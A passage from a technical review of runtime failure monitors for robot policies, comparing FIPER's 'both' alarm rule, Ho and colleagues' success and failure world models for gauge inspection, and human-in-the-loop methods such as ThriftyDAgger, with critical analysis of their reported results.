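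Speed was another reason to choose "either". In the box test with mainly erratic failures, when the box had an unfamiliar size, STAC raised its alarm after 14.7 seconds on average and the vision-language model after 21.0 seconds. An attempt lasted at most 24 seconds. Under "both", the alarm would have come only after the slower detector had reacted, when the robot might already have crushed a lid. Agia and colleagues also had no failure data for learning how to weight the detectors, so they treated the two equally. They acknowledge that "either" can add up the false alarms of both detectors and suggest more sophisticated rules as future work.

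### FIPER and the "both" rule

By contrast, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) propose FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain at the same time. They argue that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar observation, and that it can be briefly uncertain about its next action even in a successful attempt.

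It measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, applied to the policy's own encoding of its observations. This encoding tends to leave out visual details that do not matter to the policy. To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 possible plans at each planning step, depending on the task. It divides space into cells and counts where the plans place the gripper at each future moment. If $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell $c$, the entropy is

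$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and the score adds up $E$ over all the moments in the plan. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, a given moment might have two occupied cells and an entropy of 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute, because two definite options that lie far apart can have a higher variance than a vague cluster of plans.

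FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, which makes it less sensitive to brief spikes. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step. If the observations look odd early in an attempt and the actions become uncertain much later, FIPER may not raise an alarm, even though each total crossed its threshold.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To cause failures, they made changes such as resizing or moving objects, or twisting the rope about its own axis so that it bent differently. The twisted rope looks normal until the robot lays down one end and the rope springs back.

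The comparison of "both" with "either" used three kinds of threshold. The constant and whole-attempt thresholds follow the conformal methods described earlier and limit false alarms over a complete attempt. The step-by-step threshold treats each moment separately. It is lower and more sensitive, but it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms over the whole attempt. Alarm time in the table is the average share of the task's time limit that had passed before a correct alarm.

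| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Varying, whole attempt | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Varying, step by step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Varying, whole attempt | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Varying, step by step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER predicts 91% of failures even though both scores must agree before it raises an alarm, but only with the step-by-step threshold, which has no guarantee and stops about a third of successful attempts. With the two thresholds that have a guarantee, it catches 59% and 72% of failures.

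Comparing the rules at similar detection rates is fairer than comparing them at the same threshold. "Both" with the step-by-step threshold catches 91% of failures with 35% false alarms, while "either" with the constant threshold catches 93% with 57%. For these two scores, "both" is the better compromise, although "either" raises its alarms earlier. But Römer and colleagues recommend "either" where a failure could injure somebody or damage expensive equipment. They note that in logistics a misplaced object is often harmless, while a person may have to check every false alarm.

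Even the thresholds that came with a guarantee produced false alarms more often than their intended rates of 1% to 10%. The test attempts included unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful attempts to train the unfamiliarity score and to set the thresholds, which violates the guarantee's assumptions. They had 10 successes for each real task, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%.

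The window lengths and type of threshold were selected because they worked best across the same tasks used for the reported results, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The competing methods were tuned in the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair.

The benefit of requiring two scores is also uneven. The next table compares the entropy score alone with FIPER, both with step-by-step thresholds.

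| Task | Entropy alone, detection | FIPER, detection | Entropy alone, false alarms | FIPER, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 76% | 75% | 46% | 43% |
| Stacking | 84% | 84% | 39% | 38% |
| T-shaped block | 99% | 98% | 57% | 56% |
| Rope | 100% | 100% | 36% | 30% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 40% | 7% |

The average false alarm rate falls from 44% to 35%, but about three-quarters of the drop comes from the chair task, which had only 20 test attempts. The unfamiliarity score made almost no difference in the simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test attempts each. When the actions were uncertain in those tasks, the observations usually counted as unfamiliar too, even in successful attempts.

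FIPER and Sentinel use different rules largely because their parts have different false alarm rates. In the tests above, each part of Sentinel raised false alarms on at most 11% of successes, so the "either" rule remained usable. FIPER's parts are more sensitive. At each score's best settings, the entropy score alone raised false alarms on 44% of successes and the unfamiliarity score alone on 55%, so the "either" rule would have stopped most successful attempts.

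FIPER's 91% does not show that requiring both alarms would work for a failure classifier and an OOD detector. FIPER's entropy score can respond to any failure that makes the policy uncertain, including one that nobody has recorded, whereas a classifier may not respond to an unseen failure. FIPER may also miss failures in which the policy is confidently wrong, because entropy can then stay low. The covering task, where STAC caught only 12% of failures, would be a useful test of this, but it was not among FIPER's five tasks.

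### Why one score may not do both jobs

An engineer could avoid joining rules by using one score for both known and unseen failures, but research on image classifiers suggests that this is difficult. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *RCL* that common OOD detection methods can make it harder to detect ordinary misclassifications, in which a familiar image receives the wrong label.

The snap assembly shows how such a conflict can arise. The table gives invented densities for three attempts under the labels success and wedged. The sum of an attempt's two densities measures how familiar the attempt is. The confidence is the probability of the more likely label, assuming both labels are equally common.

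| Attempt | Density, success | Density, wedged | Sum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear success | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Ambiguous, really wedged | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Cracked part | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.061 | 98% |

The sum detects the cracked part but gives the ambiguous attempt the same value as the clear success. The ambiguous attempt resembles familiar inputs for which the two labels overlap. Confidence detects the ambiguous attempt but is higher for the cracked part than for the clear success. No threshold on either measure alone catches both failures and accepts the success. A method that makes a classifier's score behave more like the sum will detect unfamiliar inputs better but lose the comparison between labels that reveals a likely mistake.

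Keeping the scores separate preserves both kinds of information. A lower limit of 0.10 on the sum detects the cracked part, a lower limit of 60% on confidence detects the ambiguous attempt, and the "either" rule stops the robot in both cases.

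## A success model and a failure model on a gauge-inspection robot

The monitor that Ho and colleagues built for an inspection robot learns from recorded failures, unlike Sentinel and FIPER. It classifies each video as a success, a known failure or OOD.

An inspection robot tours a site and films gauges so that a person or program can read them. In this study a person steered the robot, so there was no policy to examine and the monitor used only the video. A video counts as a success if the camera centres the gauge and allows an accurate reading. It counts as a known failure if the reading would be wrong because the gauge is out of view, partly hidden or seen from too wide an angle. Ho and colleagues consider these cases dangerous because a wrong reading can hide an equipment fault. The OOD videos show glare, shadow or blur that prevents any reading.

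### Two world models and a frozen tokenizer

The monitor contains two world models of the same design, one trained only on successes and the other only on known failures. Neither was trained to tell successes from failures. Each predicts the next video frame, and a large prediction error suggests that the video is unlike those the model was trained on.

Both models work on latents from the Cosmos Tokenizer, the pretrained compression network that Ward and colleagues used for their data-centre robot. Ho and colleagues kept its weights fixed during training. Preprocessing shrinks each frame from 1200 × 700 to 512 × 288 pixels. The tokenizer then compresses the frame to a 32 × 18 grid, with one cell for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the world model predicts the next grid from the current one. The trainable parts take up about 60 MB, compared with 1.3 GB for the tokenizer, but each model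 still needed about 34 hours of training.

A camera resting on a gauge produces frames that hardly change. A model could therefore achieve a low error by copying the current frame, and it would then fit any steady video, good or bad. The training loss discourages this:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + (L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{cross}}) + 0.5\,L_{\text{hyb}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{rec}}$, compares the predicted frame with the real next frame. The term in brackets rewards predictions that are closer to the next frame than to the current one. The last term combines the error in the latents with a measure of visual similarity and a weak emphasis on the centre of the frame.

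Ho and colleagues tried seven scores and favoured the latent prediction error, which was also used in the data-centre tests. This error measures how far the predicted latent is from the actual one, and a video's score is its largest error.

### Four outcomes and three labels

Every video gets two scores, $\ell_s$ from the success model and $\ell_f$ from the failure model. The threshold $\eta_s$ comes from held-out successes and the threshold $\eta_f$ from held-out failures. Two decision functions compare the scores with the thresholds:

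$$D_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_s > \eta_s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad D_{\text{fail}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_f > \eta_f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means the video does not fit the model. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations, with invented scores and with thresholds of 0.30 for the success model and 0.40 for the failure model.

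| Video | $\ell_s$ | $\ell_f$ | $D_{\text{success}}$ | $D_{\text{fail}}$ | Fits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | Success model only | Success |
| Half-hidden gauge | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Failure model only | Known failure |
| Glare | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | Neither | OOD |
| Slightly oblique view | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | Both | None |

The published equations define the first three labels but omit the last case, in which a video fits both models. Ho and colleagues describe how the labels work when the score distributions are separate, so that no video fits both. On a real robot, some videos will fit both, much as an ambiguous input can receive two labels in the label sets described earlier.

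Under these equations, the failure model cannot add an alarm. A video counts as a known failure or OOD only if $D_{\text{success}} = 1$, so the success model alone already flags every such video. The failure model divides those alarms into two kinds, which may help the robot choose a response. It can also keep a bad video that fits the success model from being labeled "success", because a video that fits both models gets no label. This can make the robot safer only if the robot treats a missing label as a warning, in which case some good videos will also trigger the warning.

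The equations also have only one label for all known failures. Ho and colleagues write that their approach distinguishes among known failure modes, but a hidden gauge and a wide angle both get the label "known failure".

### Results by score

Each model was trained on only 14 videos, which lasted about 10 seconds on average, with another 6 videos for validation. Ho and colleagues used 45 successes and 37 failures to set the thresholds, then tested the monitor on another 45 successes, 37 failures and 53 OOD videos. All the recordings were made within a month at an office and an industrial site.

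Each threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. At the 90% quantile, for example, about 90% of the calibration successes score below $\eta_s$, and about 90% of the calibration failures score below $\eta_f$. The table gives the percentage of each class that received the correct label.

| Score | OOD, 90% quantile | Failure, 90% | Success, 90% | OOD, 95% quantile | Failure, 95% | Success, 95% |
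|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 90.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 75.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Training loss | 84.9 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 54.7 | 75.7 | 51.1 |
| Distance from the mean latent | 54.7 | 81.1 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 17.8 |
| Variation of the latents over time | 52.8 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 43.2 | 6.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 49.1 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 35.8 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
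| Angle from the mean latent | 39.6 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 51.4 | 28.9 |

Reconstruction error did badly because the frozen tokenizer, which NVIDIA trained to rebuild images well, also rebuilds images of failed inspections well, leaving little error to detect. The distance from the mean latent does not account for what happened before the current frame or for which directions in latent space normally vary.

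Mahalanobis distance has the highest figures, but Ho and colleagues do not recommend it. They found that it overfitted the calibration set and could reject valid successes only because they looked different. This is the instability described earlier for covariance matrices with many dimensions and few samples. Regularising the matrix made it more stable but removed much of the difference between normal and OOD videos.

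Halving the width and height of the frames hardly affected the latent prediction error. At the 90% quantile, accuracy on OOD videos rose from 90.6% to 94.3%, and the other two figures stayed the same. The monitor therefore seems to rely on the broad appearance of the scene, which is enough to detect glare or a hidden gauge but probably not a needle pointing to the wrong number.

### Why a higher quantile lowers accuracy on successes

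In this study, raising the threshold quantile from 90% to 95% lowered the latent error's accuracy on successes from 91.11% to 75.56% because of the fourth outcome. With only one OOD detector, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, so more successes should pass.

To receive the right label, a success must score at or below $\eta_s$ on the success model and above $\eta_f$ on the failure model. Raising both thresholds makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose that in the invented example $\eta_s$ rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and $\eta_f$ rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The clear view, which scored 0.20 on the success model and 0.45 on the failure model, still fits the success model, but it now also fits the failure model and loses its success label.

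The published percentages show that this happened, since they correspond to 41 correctly labelled successes out of 45 at the 90% quantile and 34 at the 95% quantile. Raising the threshold can change a decision function from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. A correctly labelled success, with values of 0 and 1, can therefore only keep its label or end up with two zeros, which means no label. At least seven of the 41 must have lost their label, and none can have become a known failure or OOD.

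At the 100% quantile, each threshold equals the highest calibration score. Only about one new success in 46 should exceed $\eta_s$, so if every run that fit the success model were labeled a success, accuracy on successes would be about 98%. The measured accuracy was 8.89%, or 4 of 45, so nearly all of the other 41 must have fit both models.

Ho and colleagues explain the effect of the quantile differently, writing that lower quantiles raised accuracy on OOD videos and reduced it on nominal ones, while higher quantiles did the opposite. A single detector behaves this way, but of their seven scores only the Mahalanobis distance does. For the other six, accuracy on successes falls as the quantile rises from 90% to 95%, and again from 95% to 100%. They call the 100% quantile overly conservative and judge 90% the best balance, which fits their results, but they do not connect the lost accuracy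 to videos that fit both models.

The same arithmetic gives the counts for the 53 OOD videos at each quantile. For the latent error at the 90% quantile, 50 videos did not fit the success model, 48 did not fit the failure model, and 48 fit neither.

| Quantile | Labelled OOD | Labelled known failure | Labelled success | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 95% | 41 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
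| 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 49 |

At the two lower quantiles, the monitor never accepted an unreadable gauge as a success. This makes it safer than the accuracy figures alone suggest, provided that the robot does not move on when a label is missing. But if the robot treated a missing label as a warning, 11 of the 45 successes would not count as successes at the 95% quantile, compared with 4 at the 90% quantile.

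An engineer could reduce the number of unlabelled videos by dividing each score by its threshold and choosing the model with the smaller ratio. With the higher thresholds, the clear view's ratios are 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 for the success model and 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for the failure model, so it would count as a success again. When the two ratios are close, the choice would be a guess, and Ho and colleagues did not test this rule.

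### No guarantee at the 95% quantile

Ho and colleagues call their thresholds conformal, but write that they cannot assume the usual guarantee because test conditions may differ from calibration conditions. They therefore choose a quantile level and accept some errors.

The choice makes a large difference here. As calculated earlier, a true conformal threshold from 37 examples with a 5% limit is the highest of the 37 scores, which for the failure model is the threshold at the 100% quantile. Only 4 of the 45 successes and 4 of the 53 OOD videos exceeded it. A video must exceed this threshold to be labelled a success or OOD, so if the failure model had been guaranteed to reject at most 5% of known failures, the monitor could have recognised at most 4 of each.

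More calibration videos would help if the highest score came from one odd recording, since the threshold would no longer have to equal the maximum, but not if failures often score as high as successes under the failure model. Ho and colleagues observe that the failure model was trained on several different kinds of failure, while the success model was trained on one consistent kind of view. A model trained on such varied failures may have to tolerate a wide range of errors, in which case many videos of successes would also fit it.

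### How firm the figures are

Ho and colleagues report over 90% accuracy on all three classes, but there are so few test videos that the true rates could be much lower. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample.

| Class | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 48 of 53 | 90.57% | 80–96% |
| Known failure | 34 of 37 | 91.89% | 79–97% |
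| Success | 41 of 45 | 91.11% | 79–96% |

These intervals treat the videos as independent. If several videos show the same gauge in the same light, the real uncertainty is larger.

The choice of settings also makes the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic. Ho and colleagues compared seven scores at three quantiles and used the test results to judge the 90% quantile best. A fair estimate would require fixing the score and quantile before measuring accuracy on new videos. The choice of score is less of a concern, since the latent error beat every other score except the Mahalanobis distance by a clear margin on OOD videos and successes. The quantile matters more, because raising it to 95% lowers the overall share of correct labels from 91% to 80%. Ho and colleagues trained three versions of each model and got consistent detection rates, which is reassuring.

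Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 290 videos, but the sets it lists contain 257. The Mahalanobis accuracies of 90.00% and 95.00% do not correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 37 or 45. Each equals the quantile it is reported for, so they may be target values entered in place of measured ones. At the 100% quantile, a few entries for other scores are possible only with the number of videos in a different class. For example, the training loss has an accuracy of 7.55% on successes, which is 4 out of 53, but there were 45 successes. The latent-error figures do correspond to whole numbers of videos in the right classes.

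### Glare, shadow and blur as the unseen cases

The study used 53 OOD videos to test the monitor on failures outside the labelled data. Neither world model was trained on such videos, but the monitor still labelled 48 of them correctly at the better quantile.

But Ho and colleagues describe these cases as not safety-critical, because the robot reports no measurement when it cannot read the gauge. The dangerous cases in their scheme are wrong readings, all of which are known failures. The study therefore did not test whether the monitor catches a new kind of dangerous misreading. If a reflection looked like a second needle, or a replacement gauge used different units, the reading could be wrong even though the picture was sharp, centred and well lit. Such a video might fit the success model and pass as a success.

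Glare, shadow and blur also change large parts of the image, which makes them relatively easy to detect with a score based on compressed frames. The study's formal model excludes such disturbances. It assumes noise-free camera images that fully reveal the state of the robot and its surroundings, which images with blur or glare do not.

The test also lacks harmless novelty, since none of the OOD videos shows an unfamiliar scene in which the robot could still read the gauge, such as a new type of dial or a repainted wall. The 4 successes without the right label at the 90% quantile came from the ordinary test set, so they don't show how often the monitor would reject a good view at a third site.

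### Timing against a human observer

At the 95% quantile, Ho and colleagues also compared when each score crossed its threshold with when a human observer could tell how the inspection would turn out. The table gives the average lead over the observer in seconds, and a negative number means the observer was faster.

| Score | OOD videos, success model | OOD videos, failure model | Successes, failure model | Failures, success model |
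|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Training loss | −1.9 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

The paper's claims of 90% accuracy and of beating the human observer thus come from different settings. The mismatch probably does not exaggerate the lead by much, because any video that crossed the 95% quantile threshold would have crossed the lower 90% threshold at the same moment or sooner.

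How the monitor turns these crossings into a label is a bigger problem. The equations set the detection time at the first moment when either score exceeds its threshold:

$$\hat k = \min\{\, t : D_{\text{success}} = 1 \ \text{or}\ D_{\text{fail}} = 1 \,\}$$

They then assign the label at $\hat k$. Unless both scores cross in the same frame, only one has crossed by then, so the label must be "success" or "known failure". Suppose glare spreads across a gauge, and the failure model's score crosses at 4 seconds and the success model's at 5. At 4 seconds the video still fits the success model but not the failure model, so the equations label it a success. By 5 seconds both scores have crossed, and the video is OOD.

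On OOD videos, the failure model's latent-error score crossed its threshold on average about 0.7 seconds before the success model's, which suggests that this order is common, although the two averages may cover different videos. The accuracy figures avoid the problem because Ho and colleagues use the highest score from each whole video. A live robot could similarly wait for a fixed period before accepting a success, but it would lose much of its lead over the observer. An OOD label also requires both crossings, so the relevant lead is at most about 1.8 seconds if the averages cover the same videos.

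The Mahalanobis distance led the human observer by 9 seconds on successes that lasted about 10 seconds, so it must have crossed its threshold almost as soon as the video began. It may have responded to something that differed between the sets of recordings from the first frame, such as the room or the light, rather than to the progress of the inspection. Lead times are informative only alongside the accuracy at the same setting, because a score that crossed its threshold at the start of every video would be earlier than any human observer.

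### The robot's response to each label

Ho and colleagues ran the monitor on a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with several gauges placed in an office. The robot carries a camera that can turn, tilt and zoom independently of its body. Each label led to a different response:

| Label | Response |
|---|---|
| Success | Wait for the command to go to the next gauge |
| Known failure | Record the gauge and return to it after surveying the rest |
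| OOD, because of a distant, blurry view | Zoom in and check the new frames |

In their view, OOD detection alone cannot provide this informative action. The responses are sensible, but the labels only partly support them. Returning later may help if a person was standing in front of the gauge, but not if a pipe blocks the view or the camera cannot reach a better angle. Zooming in helps with a distant gauge but does not remove glare. The OOD label does not distinguish blur from glare, so the robot needs other information to know whether zooming is the right response. In a small office demonstration, the experimenters can arrange for the response to match the problem.

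One classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delay. The group could not install the models on the shared robot because of restrictions on it, so the frames had to be sent to an outside computer. Three minutes is acceptable for a gauge that stays in place, as Ho and colleagues note, but it cancels a lead of two or three seconds over a human observer. They report that scoring is nearly instantaneous once the thresholds are set. The whole system needs at most about 1.5 GB of storage, so they expect it could run on the robot.

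The demonstration may also use the thresholds differently from the recorded tests. At run time, the camera captures two frames and sends them through the monitor, which gives one prediction error, whereas the thresholds come from the highest error in a whole video. A single error cannot exceed the maximum for its video, so a check on one pair of frames would exceed the thresholds less often and leave more videos without a label. Ho and colleagues plot scores over 10 seconds for one example success and one example OOD case, and the OOD score rises above its threshold as intended. They do not report how many labels were correct on the robot, so the deployment shows that the parts work together but not how reliably. On their project page, they also present it as a demonstration and refer readers to the paper for numerical results.

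### An outside test of the success model

In *Foresight*, a different group (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later ran the monitor's released code as a baseline for their own failure detector on three sets of long simulated robot manipulation tasks. They trained and calibrated only the success model, not the failure model, so they tested an ordinary OOD detector with successes as its reference data. They tried the available scores and report the best one for each set of tasks.

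| Task set | Average steps in a successful attempt | Area under the ROC curve | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The success model therefore works on more than gauges, but its accuracy falls as tasks get longer. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a mobile robot does household jobs such as fetching hot dogs and microwaving them. A single image from such a job may look normal even though the robot skipped an earlier step. The gauge monitor's world model predicts the next frame from the current one and lacks the long memory needed to detect the skipped step. The sets also differ in robot, policy and scenery, so task length may not explain the whole decline.

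The balanced accuracies are somewhat generous because Zhang and colleagues chose the quantile that gave the best result for each method. For the gauge monitor, this meant a nominal false alarm rate of 20% or 25%. With its quantile chosen the same way, FAIL-Detect scored 0.82, 0.50 and 0.52 on the three sets, so the success model did about as well on the shortest tasks and better on the longer two. Foresight scored 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78, but it learned from failures as well as successes and had access to the robot's planned actions.

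Zhang and colleagues say they left out the failure model because their data had no separate OOD set and because Ho and colleagues had reported that the success model performed better. But the data did include labelled failures, so Zhang and colleagues could have trained a failure model and measured how often a video fitted both models.

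## Asking a person for help and learning from the answer

A person who looks at the scene can often work out how a robot should recover, which an OOD alarm does not indicate. Several monitors therefore alert a human operator when either the failure classifier or the OOD detector raises an alarm. The operator steers the robot out of trouble by remote control, and the recording is used to train the policy and sometimes the monitor, so an unseen failure can become a known one.

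Researchers call this approach interactive imitation learning. In its simplest form, an operator watches the robot constantly and takes over whenever it seems to need help, so each robot needs its own operator. If an automatic monitor alerts the operator when help is needed, one person can supervise several robots.

### Novelty or risk in ThriftyDAgger

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) gave a robot two reasons to ask a person for help. The first is novelty, which they measured by training several policies on different random samples of the same human demonstrations and checking how much the policies' proposed actions vary. The policies tend to agree in states that the demonstrations cover and to disagree elsewhere.

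The second reason is risk. A robot can be in a familiar state and still be likely to fail, for example when it lowers a ring over a tight-fitting cylinder. A network $Q$ estimates the chance of reaching the goal, discounted by how long that will take. It learns from recorded steps, including the robot's own attempts, by moving its estimate towards the target

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a goal state} \\ \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{risk} = 1 - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

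where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1 and $a_{t+1}$ is the action the policy would take next. If the robot is certain to succeed in $k$ steps, $Q$ equals $\gamma^k$.

Because of the discount, the risk depends on the robot's distance from the goal as well as on the danger it is in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$. A robot 10 steps from the goal with a 50% chance of success has a risk of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.55$. Any fixed threshold that stops the second robot also stops the first. Liu and colleagues later saw this pattern in practice, with false alarms early in a task and missed failures towards the end.

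ThriftyDAgger calls the operator when either novelty or risk passes its threshold. It returns control only when the robot's proposed action is close to what the operator is doing and the risk is below its median for states the robot has visited. These stricter conditions make interventions longer but prevent control from switching back and forth every few steps.

The user sets the thresholds by choosing a budget, such as calls for help on 1% of steps. With that budget, each threshold is the score that 1% of previously visited states exceed. Because the budget applies to each signal separately, the total can be higher. In the main experiment, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, together nearly twice the budget. The budget limits the operator's workload but not the number of failures the monitor misses.

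In that experiment, a simulated arm picked up a ring and placed it over a cylinder. The table compares the full method with versions that use only one signal, and with an operator who watches constantly and decides when to take over. It gives the average number of human actions per successful training attempt.

| Who or what triggers help | Success without help | Success with help | Human actions in training |
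|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Operator's own judgement | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

The full method also collected the most human actions, so its policy may have improved partly because it had more data to learn from. The extra data cannot fully explain the improvement, since the risk-only version collected almost as many actions and did no better than the novelty-only version. Each version also trained its own policy, so the success rates with help do not measure the quality of the monitor alone.

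Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs for the next-best method on each measure. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the trained policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

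### Two hundred simulated futures

ThriftyDAgger judges the current state and the next action. The monitor that Liu and colleagues built in 2023 looks further ahead, using a world model that shares its latents with the policy. At each check, it works as follows:

1. An encoder converts the camera images and the robot's joint readings into a latent.
2. The policy chooses an action for that latent, and the world model predicts the next latent. Repeating this gives a future of 10 steps. The world model includes a random element, so the monitor can generate 200 different futures.
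3. The monitor measures how far the predicted latents are from their nearest neighbours in the expert demonstrations. If the average distance over the futures exceeds 0.06, the situation is OOD and the monitor calls the operator.
4. Otherwise, a failure classifier rates the futures. If the average rating exceeds 0.6, the current step counts as a predicted failure.
5. The monitor calls the operator once 5 of the last 10 steps count as predicted failures.

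The last step filters out brief errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of steps at random, the chance of at least five flags in a given group of ten would be 0.16%. But real errors tend to persist over neighbouring steps, so the filter helps less than that. The filter also delays the alarm until the fifth flag, although looking 10 steps ahead can make up for the delay.

Averaging over futures can also cause the monitor to miss less likely failures. Suppose the robot has a 30% chance of dropping a part, and the classifier scores the 60 futures with a drop at 1 and the other 140 at 0. The average is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.6, so the monitor doesn't call for help. That threshold suits failures that are more likely than not, but a 30% chance of dropping something fragile may also justify a call.

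The system calls the operator to watch the robot, and the operator then decides whether to take over. A false alarm therefore takes some of the operator's attention but need not interrupt the task. The decision to take over also provides a label for training.

### Interventions as failure labels

To train the classifier, Liu and colleagues label as failures the steps just before an operator takes over. The operator has usually seen something going wrong by then, so these steps provide examples of trouble before it becomes irreversible, and the robot doesn't have to break anything to produce them.

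The classifier labels steps as failure, normal robot operation or human intervention. Liu and colleagues separate the steps before a takeover from those during it because the two often look alike. When the gripper is beside a misaligned gear, the robot may be about to jam it, or the operator may already be correcting the mistake. The researchers report that the separate labels improved the classifier's accuracy.

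On each new task, an operator must supervise the entire first round of deployment because there are no earlier interventions to learn from. The monitor reduces the workload only from the second round onwards, and by then the classifier has been trained only on the failures that occurred in the first.

The labels also depend on what the operator notices. If the operator cannot see a hairline crack in a camera part, they don't take over, and the steps before the failure are labeled normal. The classifier then learns to treat signs of this failure as normal, which is worse than having no example of it. A late takeover can also leave the first signs of trouble labeled normal. A nervous operator can take over during harmless movements, which are then labeled as failures.

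This problem can grow in later rounds, when the operator watches only when called. If neither detector flags a failure, no operator is called and the failure gets no intervention label. Recording the final outcome of every attempt, as *ReAP* does, would reveal some of these missed failures if somebody checks the outcome.

### How often help saved the task

Liu and colleagues tested the system over three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones. After each round, they retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data collected so far. The table gives the success rate in the third round, including attempts that the operator rescued. PATO and MoMaRT are earlier monitors that check for uncertainty or unfamiliar images without learning from labelled failures.

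| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | MoMaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, simulated | 100.0% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Threading, simulated | 98.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Packing coffee pods, real | 92.5% | 57.5% | – | – |
| Assembling gears, real | 82.9% | 70.0% | – | – |

The paper's headline gain of 40% on real hardware is relative. The average rises from 63.8% to 87.7%, or about 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar across methods, so extra help does not explain the gap. But their policy, unlike ThriftyDAgger's, learned from a fully supervised first round, so the comparison covers the whole training process as well as the monitor.

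In a second test, Liu and colleagues evaluated the monitors alone. An operator supervised complete attempts and took over when something looked unsafe, and the monitors' alarms were compared with those interventions using two measures. The first, intersection over union, is the number of steps marked by both the operator and the monitor divided by the number marked by at least one of them. If each marks 20 steps and 10 of them coincide, the result is 10/30, or 0.33. The second is the average distance in steps from alarms to the closest intervention and from interventions to the closest alarm, so a lower value is better.

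| Task | Overlap, Liu and colleagues | Overlap, best baseline | Distance, Liu and colleagues | Distance, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.279 | 0.153 | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| Threading | 0.317 | 0.078 | 30.1 | 47.1 |
| Coffee pods | 0.205 | 0.103 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
| Gears | 0.255 | 0.197 | 23.5 | 27.9 |

The new monitor did better on every task, but an overlap of 0.2 to 0.3 means that most of the marked steps did not match. Some of the mismatch may be useful, since an alarm that comes before the operator reacts lowers the overlap. The test also favours a monitor trained on interventions, because the operator's interventions serve as the correct answers. Each task had only one operator, so the classifier probably learned the habits of the person whose judgement it was tested against.

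Liu and colleagues also ran the two simulated tasks using the third-round policy with only the OOD detector or only the failure classifier. The full monitor achieved a higher success rate than either alone. In their examples, the OOD detector detected unfamiliar situations at a coarse level, while the classifier caught small errors at critical moments. Unlike the tests of Sentinel and FIPER, this experiment covers the full combination of an OOD detector and a failure classifier. However, if the thresholds are unchanged, two detectors call for help at least as often as one, so part of the gain may come from extra supervision.

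### One world model for many tasks

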